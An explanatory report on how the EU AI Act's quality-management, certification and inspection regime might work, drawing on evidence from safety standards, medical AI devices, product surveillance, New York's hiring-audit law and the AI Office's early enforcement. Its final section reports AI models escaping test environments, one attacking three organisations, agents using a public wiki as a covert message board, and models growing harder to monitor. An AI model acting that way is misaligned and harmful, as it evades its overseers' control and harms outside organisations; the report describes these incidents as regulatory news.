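The invented 20% matches a real estimate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard on which ISO 45001 is based. It combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data, matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, and compared how their injury records changed. It estimated that certified workplaces had 20% fewer injury and illness cases than they would have had without certification, and 24% fewer cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

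Safer workplaces were also more likely to adopt certified systems. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health safety management systems make safer workplace*, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting such a system in the next two years. Bureau Veritas sells these certificates, but it had little reason to invent this result, because it makes the raw safety record of certified firms less impressive.

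Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges. They found that safety, sales, labour productivity and profitability all improved compared with what they would have expected without certification. If firms had used the certificate only to improve their reputation with customers, sales should have risen and little else should have changed. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations and little slack between steps. Lo and colleagues used research spending as one sign of complexity, and AI developers spend heavily on research, but a result from factories may not hold for software.

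ISO 9001, the general quality standard, did less for safety. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and their total injury costs did not fall. ISO 9001 is aimed at delivering consistent products, so this result is consistent with the idea that a management system mainly improves what it is aimed at. EN 18286 is aimed at compliance with the AI Act, so it will improve safety only as far as compliance does.

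Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, by comparing nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. After allowing for past compliance and the facilities' choice to join, they found that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification. Other researchers were less optimistic about environmental management systems, as *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* notes.

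In all these cases the firms chose to adopt the standard, whereas Article 17 is compulsory. The closest parallel is therefore the set of American state laws studied in *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007). In the 1990s, 14 states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. Most of these laws did not require the factory to carry out the plan. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws, and estimated that the laws reduced toxic releases by nearly 30%. The effect faded after about six years.

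The state decided which factories had to plan, so good factories could not opt in, though states with strong environmental policies may have been more likely to pass such laws. The factories also reported their own releases. Even so, it is encouraging that merely requiring factories to plan had a measurable effect, probably because managers who had to look for waste found some that was cheap to remove. An AI provider that has to look for errors may also find some that are easy to fix, but those will run out.

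### Certified, but not in use

An average gain of 20% can hide firms that obtained the certificate but changed little, which researchers call symbolic adoption. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that, among facilities certified to ISO 14001, those that had implemented the standard poorly had worse environmental results than those that had implemented it well.

Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed ISO 9000-certified firms in China and found that they applied the standard more seriously when their customers monitored them. A hospital that buys brain-scan software could monitor its supplier. An employer that buys a CV-sorting tool is less likely to do so, because the person harmed is the applicant.

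Firms that join a safety programme without outside checks can do worse than firms that stay out. After the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India, the American chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow a set of management practices. King and Lenox (2000) found that between 1987 and 1996 members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical firms. The programme then had no outside audits or real penalties, so a firm with a bad record could join for the reputation.

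Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when firms keep promises to police their own compliance. They studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made this commitment. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

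The most relevant evidence for the AI Act may come from medical device factories. In *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, Gray, Anand and Roth (2015) compared certified factories with similar uncertified ones, using inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no stake in the certificates. Factories that were certified early followed proper procedures better than the uncertified ones. The advantage was smaller for those certified later, presumably because more of them sought certification only to keep up. Compliance also got worse in the years after certification. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, Gray and other colleagues found a similar decline in drug factories, though FDA inspections interrupted it.

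### What to expect from EN 18286

No outcome study of EN 18286 can exist yet, because no provider has to comply with Article 17 before December 2027. Researchers will then need several years of data on errors or harm, and for most kinds of AI nobody is collecting comparable figures now. Authorities could establish a baseline by testing a sample of products before the rules apply.

A comparison group will also be hard to find, because every provider of a new high-risk system must have a quality management system. Researchers could compare new systems with those that are exempt because they were already on the market, or providers that follow EN 18286 with those that designed their own procedures. In both cases providers partly choose their own group, so the comparison would again be subject to selection bias.

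Until then, studies of other standards suggest that providers that adopt EN 18286 well before the deadline are probably better than average, while those that adopt it in November 2027 because they have to may not be. By then, adoption will be less useful for choosing a supplier. Many providers, including those that make CV-sorting tools, will also apply the standard without being certified.

The average effect will probably be modest compared with the differences between products. If brain-scan software misses 10% of bleeds and a good management system reduces the misses by a fifth, as OHSAS 18001 did with injuries, the software would still miss 8%. If rival products range from 3% to 15%, a hospital would learn far more from a fair test of each product than from knowing which makers have a certified system.

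The effect should also be smaller for harms that the provider never hears about. A factory manager usually learns of a crushed hand the same day, but the provider of a CV-sorting tool may never learn of a wrongful rejection, and its procedures for correcting errors can't start until somebody detects one. How well a management system reduces discrimination therefore depends on the quality of the testing it requires.

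The providers that most need a better management system are probably the least likely to use one. For firms with poor past performance, Coglianese and Crum would impose stricter duties, such as more frequent monitoring or approval of the firm's management plan by the regulator. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities no power to approve a provider's procedures in advance, but they can inspect a provider with a bad record more often.

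### Records that show a system in use

An inspector who wants to know whether staff use the system has to look beyond the manual, to what happened when something went wrong. Some records are hard to produce without having done the work:

| Record | Sign of a system in use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | The provider's own tests and monitoring find most faults before customers do | Staff can log trivial faults to improve the share |
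| Releases stopped | Some versions failed a test and waited, and a named person made the decision | A careful team may fix problems before the formal test |
| Corrections made | Every customer received the fix, and a new test showed that it worked | Staff can close an entry without a new test |
| Internal audits | Findings appear throughout the year, and managers acted on them | Staff can write them all in the weeks before an outside audit |

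Suppose one maker of brain-scan software logged 40 faults last year, found 34 of them itself and delayed three releases. Another logged two faults, both reported by hospitals, and delayed no releases. The first maker's record is better evidence of a working management system, even though it shows more faults. The second maker may simply have better software, so the inspector also needs test results.

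The inspector can also start from the software instead of the log. Developers normally keep a history of every code change, so the inspector can pick ten past fixes at random and ask for the fault report, the decision and the new test for each. If 30% of fixes lack these records, there is a 97% chance that the sample will include at least one of them. The inspector needs to choose the fixes, because a firm could select only those with complete records.

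The quality manager at the drug factory in Braithwaite's study tested his laboratory by secretly giving it weak samples. An authority could also test a software maker this way. With a hospital's help, it could use the ordinary complaints channel to report a real scan that the software had misread. A month later, it could check whether the maker had logged the complaint, looked for similar errors and, if necessary, told other hospitals.

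None of this replaces measuring results. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the success of management systems as a policy tool depends on reliable measures of firms' environmental performance. For AI, equivalent measures would have to come from the accuracy standard, or from sector standards that don't exist yet.

If authorities fined a provider for every fault in its own log, providers would soon record fewer faults. Authorities could instead inspect often and fine providers only for faults they hid or left uncorrected. Short and Toffel's results fit this approach, since firms kept their promises best when regulators watched them closely but had not used threats to obtain those promises.

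## AI medical devices already sold under EU rules

Since around 2010, hospitals in the EU have been buying AI software that reads medical scans. The software reaches them through the kind of system the AI Act will use: general requirements in law, harmonised standards, notified bodies and a CE marking. This makes medical AI the nearest thing to a trial run for the AI Act. Researchers can't see the manufacturers' files, so they have searched for published studies, read company websites and counted recalls.

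### Risk classes and clinical evidence

Device law sorts products by risk, from class I to class III. Under the directive that applied until May 2021, makers could put much of their AI software in class I and certify it themselves. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2021) lists 100 CE-marked products on sale in April 2020, with 32 in class I and 53 in class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body. Products that did the same job, such as finding a blocked artery in the brain, were sometimes in different classes, so a maker could need an outside check when its rival did not.

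Under the MDR, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Most diagnostic AI must therefore now be assessed by a notified body, although makers can keep selling some products certified under the old directive for a transitional period.

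The boundaries between the classes are open to argument. A missed brain bleed can kill, which points to class III for the brain-scan software. But its maker could argue for a lower class because a radiologist still reads every scan and the software only changes the order. The class affects what the public can see, because only class III and implantable devices need a public summary of their safety and clinical performance.

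Every maker must do a clinical evaluation. The maker reviews the scientific literature on its device or an equivalent one, adds the results of any clinical investigations, and considers the alternatives for patients. It must keep the evaluation up to date after the device goes on sale. The MDR generally requires a new clinical investigation only for class III and implantable devices. For other devices, the maker specifies and justifies how much evidence is needed, and the amount must be "appropriate" to the device and its purpose.

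The AI Act uses the same word for accuracy. The harmonised standards for devices cover subjects such as quality and risk management but set no pass mark for diagnostic AI, so the notified body has to judge whether the maker's evidence is enough.

### Published studies of 100 products, then 173

Van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on each of their 100 products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products on sale in March 2023. Both studies rated the papers on a six-level scale. For the brain-scan software, a level 2 paper would count how many bleeds the software flags by itself. A level 3 paper would test whether radiologists diagnose better with it, and a level 5 paper would test whether patients do better. Level 6 papers examine costs.

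| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with a paper at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% |
| Papers that the maker neither funded nor co-wrote | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that collected their data prospectively, instead of using old scans | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from more than one centre | 30% | 41% |

The last three rows compare the 237 papers in the first study with the 421 papers added by the second. The declines in independent and prospective papers are small enough to be due to chance. Independence matters because a manufacturer that pays for a study may not publish results it dislikes.

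Evidence grew partly because products had been on sale for longer. Among the 85 products in both studies, the share with a paper rose from 39% to 81%. Only about half of the 88 newer products had a paper, so a hospital that buys software soon after its launch will often find no papers on it. More than half of the products with any evidence had only one to three papers.

Brain imaging had the most products, but most of them had only lower-level evidence or none. Chest imaging had the most products with higher-level evidence. Breast imaging has since moved ahead in testing AI in actual screening programmes, through MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, and PRAIM, a large German study. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* (2023) found independent papers for only 7 of 21 products, and none of those papers showed that patients recovered better.

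The MDR requires clinical evidence from every maker but does not require publication, so a company may have shown its notified body a sound study that it never sent to a journal. These figures therefore do not show that a third of the products lack clinical evidence. For software that only measures something a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand, Van Leeuwen and colleagues thought that an accuracy study might be enough.

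The stricter law also seems to have slowed the market. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They suggest that investors had lost interest and that the MDR had made certification slower and more expensive. The rules may have kept out weak products, delayed good ones, or both. Nobody can tell which from the published papers, because the count leaves out products that never reached the market.

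### What makers disclose

Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looked for public information on 14 class IIb radiology products in January 2023. They searched company websites, the EU device database and open-access papers with a company co-author. They then scored each product on 55 questions, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial answer.

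The median score was 29%, and the range ran from 6% to 61%. Makers described what their software was for much better than how they had built it or where it might fail:

- **Training data:** seven makers' products came with no public information about it, and only three with the patients' characteristics.
- **Performance:** ten products had published results, but only five had any comparison between groups of patients.
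- **Limits:** seven products came with some warning about where the software might not work. None covered patient groups, clinical settings and scanner models together.
- **Monitoring for bias after sale:** no maker published anything.

The maker of Transpara, a breast-screening product, disclosed that its training data overrepresented Western populations and that this might explain weaker results in an Asian setting. A hospital in Asia could act on that disclosure instead of having to discover the weakness on its own patients.

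The scores are rough because one researcher did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each company's website. They also exclude independent papers, since the study looked at what the makers themselves disclosed, so a patient group that read those papers too could learn more. A company could get a high score with wrong answers, and a company with a low score may still have given the information to authorities or customers.

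### What EUDAMED now makes public

In 2020, no public database existed for verifying CE markings, so Van Leeuwen and colleagues had to ask the companies for certificates. They could not establish the risk class of 15 products. The EU's device database, EUDAMED, was years late. By January 2023 it contained only four of Fehr and colleagues' 14 products, and it listed one of those in a different class from the one they had found elsewhere.

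The EU's medical device database has improved. *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/2371* declared four parts of it ready, covering companies, devices, notified bodies and their certificates, and market surveillance. MedTech Europe reported that their use became mandatory on 28 May 2026. Makers must now register a new device before its first sale. The deadline for registering older devices passed on 28 November 2026, but notified bodies have until May 2027 to enter older certificates.

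A patient can therefore look up who makes a device, its class and, increasingly, which notified body certified it. The part on market surveillance is closed to the public, according to BASG, the Austrian regulator. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the parts on incidents and clinical investigations were still under development when the Commission declared the others ready. A hospital cannot learn from the four parts in use how many bleeds the software misses.

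The AI Act won't fill this gap. Its public database is for systems with a use listed in Annex III, not for AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Recalls and safety alerts

If notified bodies approved weak products, more problems might appear after sale. Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, tested this on 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that entered the EU market between 2005 and 2010. Authorities or makers had issued safety alerts or recalls for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the US. After adjustment for factors such as device type and company size, the rate was 2.9 times as high for the EU-first devices (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

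The result fits the view that European approval was too easy, but it could also arise because the first users of any new device discover its faults, whichever country they are in. The study predates the MDR and did not cover AI.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, half within about 15 months. The researchers also searched the websites of authorities in 18 European countries for field safety notices, in which makers tell users about a problem and its correction. They found 179 notices about 39 of the devices. The study doesn't give a European rate because it did not establish how many of the 903 were on sale in Europe.

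Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed for other differences, such as whether the maker sold the software with hardware. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. These results are only weak evidence that clinical studies reduce recalls.

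For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, the researchers found no problem report in the American database and no European safety notice. They matched records by name and may have missed some, but outsiders who relied on these sources would have had little warning of about half the recalls.

### Why one hospital may not notice a fault

AI software can become less accurate while still running normally. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, its brain-scan software's sensitivity might drop from 95% to 85% on the new images. If the hospital scans 1,000 heads a month and 20 show bleeding, the software would go from missing about one bleed a month to missing about three. Radiologists could easily mistake one such month for bad luck, because even at the old sensitivity the software would miss three or more bleeds in about one month out of 13. Across ten such hospitals, the misses would rise from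 about 10 to about 30 out of 200 bleeds a month, which chance would almost never produce.

Under the MDR, the maker must collect experience from the device's use, report serious incidents and look for trends. It could pool hospitals' results, but it does not have to publish them. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) sets out non-binding recommendations from the European Society of Radiology that hospitals should be able to request pooled performance data on the software they use, and that makers should state its original accuracy with a confidence interval. In a survey by the society, only 29% of the radiologists who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the MDR and its rules on monitoring after sale.

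Only 58% of hospitals in a national American sample monitored their AI after introducing it, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026).

The problem would be worse if software reported normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, because nobody would see the cases it missed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) says incident reports would probably not be enough for this use, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. That would produce a measured error rate, which an authority could ask for.

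### What the confidential file hides

The MDR, published on EUR-Lex, requires everyone who applies it to protect trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. Makers and notified bodies were already reluctant to share clinical data under the older directives. When researchers asked about 192 devices subject to British safety alerts between 2006 and 2010, only four makers supplied the information, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reproduces a reply to another request that withheld the data on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

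If the brain-scan software is in class IIb, an outsider can find out the following:

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Does the software have a certificate, and from whom? | Yes, in EUDAMED, once the notified body has entered it |
| Has the maker published safety notices? | Mostly, on national authorities' websites |
| How many bleeds were in the test, and from which hospitals? | Only if the maker or a researcher published it |
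| How well does it find small bleeds? | Only if somebody published it, or by testing the software |
| Did the notified body read this product's file, or only a sample of the maker's other files? | No |
| Has accuracy changed since the sale? | No, unless the hospitals measure it |

Makers have a fair claim to keep their code secret, and perhaps their training data, because rivals could use them. The claim is much weaker for test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build the software from a report that it caught 190 of 200 bleeds, including 41 of 50 small ones.

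The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises. These often give little detail, but Ren and colleagues used them to identify 218 AI devices without a clinical performance study. Nobody outside the regulatory system can make the same count for Europe.

The EU could extend the public summary required for class III devices to diagnostic software in classes IIa and IIb. Small companies would object to the extra work, although they already have to write the clinical evaluation that the summary would draw on. The notified body would check the summary, as it does for class III. A hospital could then run the software on its own scans and check whether the published sensitivity held for its patients.

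## What inspectors find when they check products and AI systems

A market surveillance authority can test a hospital's brain-scan software and demand the file behind it, which the hospital can't read. Authorities have used these powers on ordinary products for decades and have published some of the results. The record for AI is much shorter. The best-documented case is a New York City law on hiring software, and the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months.

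### Who inspects, and with what powers

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* governs market surveillance for most products that carry the CE marking. Each member state names its own authorities and usually splits the work among several, such as a communications regulator for radio equipment and a medicines agency for medical devices.

All of them can demand documents, order products off the market, enter a firm's premises without warning, and get access to the software built into a product. They can also buy samples under a false identity and take them apart.

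The regulation's chapter on the *Organisation, activities and obligations of market surveillance authorities* requires checks "on an adequate scale". It sets no number, whereas the vehicle rules require one check per 40,000 registrations. Inspectors must check documents but test products only "where appropriate", and they must take account of any certificate or test report from an accredited body. They choose products by risk, considering the likely hazards, the firm's past record and consumer complaints. In 2024, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, or about 46,000 across the EU.

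Under the AI Act, inspectors can also see the data a provider used for training and testing, and can ask for the source code if other checks have not shown whether the system complies. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* adds that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to these authorities.

Inspectors can also buy samples remotely, which works well for software. An inspector could sign up for a CV-sorting tool as an ordinary employer and upload 500 pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one has a male first name and the other a female one. A tool that ignored first names would give both CVs in a pair the same score. The provider would not know about the test until the authority contacted it.

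### Paperwork and laboratory results

National inspectors sometimes run joint campaigns in which several countries sample one kind of product and score the paperwork and the laboratory results separately. EMC ADCO, the group through which inspectors cooperate on electromagnetic interference (such as a lamp disturbing radio reception), reports on one for microwave ovens in *13th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2020-21* (2022). Obelis' *EMC ADCO publishes its market surveillance report on microwave ovens* gives the paperwork scores.

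R&TTE ADCO's older *R&TTE Market surveillance campaign II* covered short-range radio devices, a category that includes wireless doorbells. EMC ADCO also tested a very small sample of solar inverters, which turn current from solar panels into mains electricity.

| Products | Number | Paperwork in order | Passed the technical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio devices | 180 (169 tested) | 42% | 56% |
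| Solar inverters | 12 | 33% | 25% |
| Microwave ovens | 62 | 73% | 79% |

The CE marking was almost useless as a guide to whether a product complied. It was correct on 92% of the inverters, although only three of the 12 met the harmonised standard. In EMC ADCO's *10th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2018*, inspectors had no objection to the marking on any of 46 power-line adapters, which send internet data through household wiring. The paperwork was in order for 61% of the adapters, but only 17% had no fault of any kind. A check of the documents alone would therefore have passed about 28 adapters, of which at least 20 had some other fault, presumably interference.

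Many products have the opposite problem and pass the tests without adequate paperwork. Only 12% of the short-range devices that inspectors examined had adequate technical documentation, although more than half passed the tests. In EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020), 75% of 97 LED lighting products passed the interference tests but only 40% were compliant overall. About a third of the products passed in the laboratory but failed on something else, probably paperwork. In EMC ADCO's *14th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2021-22* (2023), 63% of 78 USB hubs passed the interference tests and 47% were compliant overall.

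The microwave ovens give a rough idea of how well paperwork predicts performance. Of the 62 ovens, 38 (61%) were compliant. If "compliant" means that both the paperwork and the interference results were in order, then 7 of the 45 ovens with good paperwork (16%) failed in the laboratory, compared with 6 of the 17 with bad paperwork (35%). Bad paperwork may be a warning sign, but with so few ovens the difference could easily be due to chance.

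These tests measured interference, and a USB hub that causes interference is a much smaller problem than a charger that gives someone a shock. But after a radio equipment campaign by 23 authorities in 2008 and 2009, R&TTE ADCO reached a conclusion that applies more widely, that authorities need to test products even when the file looks right. Some makers had also put false notified body numbers on their products.

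### Why the failure rates look so high

In joint EU tests of consumer goods in 2022, 261 of 431 samples failed, according to the *CASP report PSA Final report*. In the 2025 tests of toys and small electronics from online marketplaces, 84% of products were dangerous.

ComReg's *Product Safety Unit Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that Ireland's communications regulator inspected 10,318 products at customs and found that 63% did not comply. But 78% of the non-compliant products had no CE marking, so the result mostly measures a fault visible on the box. ComReg opened 47 investigations, banned the sale of six products and recalled one.

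Inspectors chose products they expected to be unsafe, so these figures are not estimates of how many products on sale are unsafe. Suppose 10,000 kinds of toy are on sale and 1,000 of them, or 10%, are dangerous. Inspectors suspect a group of 2,000 cheap imports, which contains 800 of the dangerous toys. They test 200 toys from that group and find about 80 dangerous ones. The reported rate is 40%, four times the true rate, while the rate among toys outside the group is only 2.5%. The inspectors still made the right choice, because 200 toys picked at random would have included only about 20 dangerous ones.

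Inspection figures can also miss faults. ADCO R&TTE's *Market surveillance statistics 2012* (2018) explains that its radio data could not show the general level of compliance, partly because many authorities stop checking a product as soon as they find one fault. A radio with a missing label may never be tested in a laboratory, so nobody learns whether it also causes interference.

Random samples are rare for manufactured goods, but the EU takes them for food. National laboratories test food for pesticide residues every year, and choose many of the samples because they suspect a problem. In one part of the programme, they randomly sample the same few foods in every country. According to the European Food Safety Authority, 3.7% of all 110,829 samples in 2022 exceeded the legal limit, compared with 1.6% of the 11,727 in the random part. The mix of foods also differs, so targeting suspect food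 may not explain the whole gap.

Authorities could do something similar for AI. Nobody has a complete list of the toys on sale in the EU, but the AI Act's public database will list most systems with an Annex III use. Each year, an authority could draw 50 entries at random, test those systems and publish the failure rate, then spend the rest of its budget on the systems that worry it most. The sample would miss providers that never registered, so inspectors would need to look for those separately.

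### Whether inspection changes what firms do

The evidence that inspections improve safety is stronger than the evidence that certificates do, because California's workplace safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 firms in dangerous industries that were randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar firms that had been eligible for a random inspection in the same year.

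Injury claims fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of those claims fell by 26%. The researchers valued the reduction at about $355,000 per inspection, counting medical costs and lost earnings over five years. They found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The 9.4% is smaller than the 20% that researchers estimated for certified safety management systems, but it is more trustworthy because the Californian firms did not choose whether to be inspected.

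Random inspections still prevent fewer injuries than targeted ones could. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a federal programme that also allocated some inspections at random, and estimated that each random inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest effect. The model needed data from the random inspections, so an authority has a reason to keep some even if it targets the rest.

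Inspections can also affect firms that inspectors don't visit. Johnson (2020) found that after the same federal agency began issuing press releases about large fines, workplaces near the fined ones and in the same industry broke fewer rules. He estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. An authority that keeps its findings confidential loses this effect.

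These studies concern visible hazards, such as a missing guard on a saw, and employers who pay part of the cost of an injury through their insurance. The provider of a CV-sorting tool pays nothing when the tool rejects a qualified woman, so it has less reason to keep looking for faults after an inspection. Inspectors would probably have to return more often to get the same effect.

### New York's law on hiring software

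New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what happens when a law requires AI audits but few people check compliance. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor test them each year for race and gender bias. It must also publish the result and tell applicants about the tool. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) lists fines of $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

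The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

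*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the other employers may not use automated hiring tools. Some may use one but consider it outside the law, since the law applies only to tools that largely determine the decision and each employer judges this for itself. Others may be breaking the law. The paper calls this result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell which explanation applies to which employer.

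Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools could be fair, or an employer with a bad result could have stopped using its tool or decided that the law did not cover it, and so never published the audit.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited its work between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the result in December 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors reviewed 32 companies that the department had checked and found 17 cases of possible non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

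The department had particular trouble when an employer did not disclose its use of AI or publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. So the checks worked worst on the employers most likely to be breaking the law. Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often do not know that software has screened them.

The two sets of findings suggest how little a clean result would have meant. If the department's method catches about one problem in 17, or 6%, there would be a 14% chance of finding none even if all 32 companies had a problem. With a perfect method and 32 companies chosen at random, finding no problems would rule out a failure rate above about 9%. An authority that reports no violations therefore needs to publish how many firms it checked, how it chose them and how it checked them.

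The AI Act avoids one of the New York law's weaknesses because providers must register even the Annex III systems they consider harmless, which gives inspectors a list of these claims to check. But the Act still relies on inspectors to find firms that don't register.

### Which countries have AI inspectors

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which designates certifiers. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute:

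| Status in June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both authorities named | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| One named, or a law or announcement pending | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither named | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Some of these countries have probably made progress since. Poland's lower house passed its law that same month, and the German government had sent a draft to parliament. The Commission's official list was shorter still. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted eight national contact points on it, three of which were still awaiting a final national decision. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta were missing, although all four had named their authorities by June.

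A country on the list may still have nobody who can test an AI system. Ireland gave the job to 15 existing bodies, so inspectors cover industries they know, but each body needs people who understand AI. Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, so only one office needs AI expertise, but that office will have to judge both exam software and credit scoring.

Inspectors can't yet enforce the requirements for high-risk systems, which don't apply until December 2027, but the bans on practices such as social scoring have applied since February 2025. If Austria or Belgium had issued no fines under these bans by June 2026, that would show only that no authority there was responsible for looking for violations.

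Authorities that protect fundamental rights are further ahead. All 27 countries have named theirs, and for high-risk systems listed in Annex III these authorities can demand any documents that the AI Act requires. An equality body that suspected a CV-sorting tool of discrimination could not order it off the market, but could demand its documents even if the country's market surveillance authority was slow to act.

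### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes four main powers that the AI Office has had over providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to reduce risks or take a model off the market, and impose fines. A company can also be fined for giving a false or incomplete answer to a request for information.

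The Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for when they fall short. The dialogues may well improve companies' practices, but they leave almost no public record, so an outsider can't tell whether the Office raised a problem and the company fixed it, or whether nobody raised it.

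The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent out requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 companies received them, mostly ones that were not already in informal contact with the Office. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

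By then the Office had serious incidents to deal with. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this.

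The Commission would not say when the report arrived. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's managers had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether the report was on time.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as the first test of the rules. The Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder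 to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A spokesperson answered that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had therefore not yet formally evaluated either company's models under the Act.

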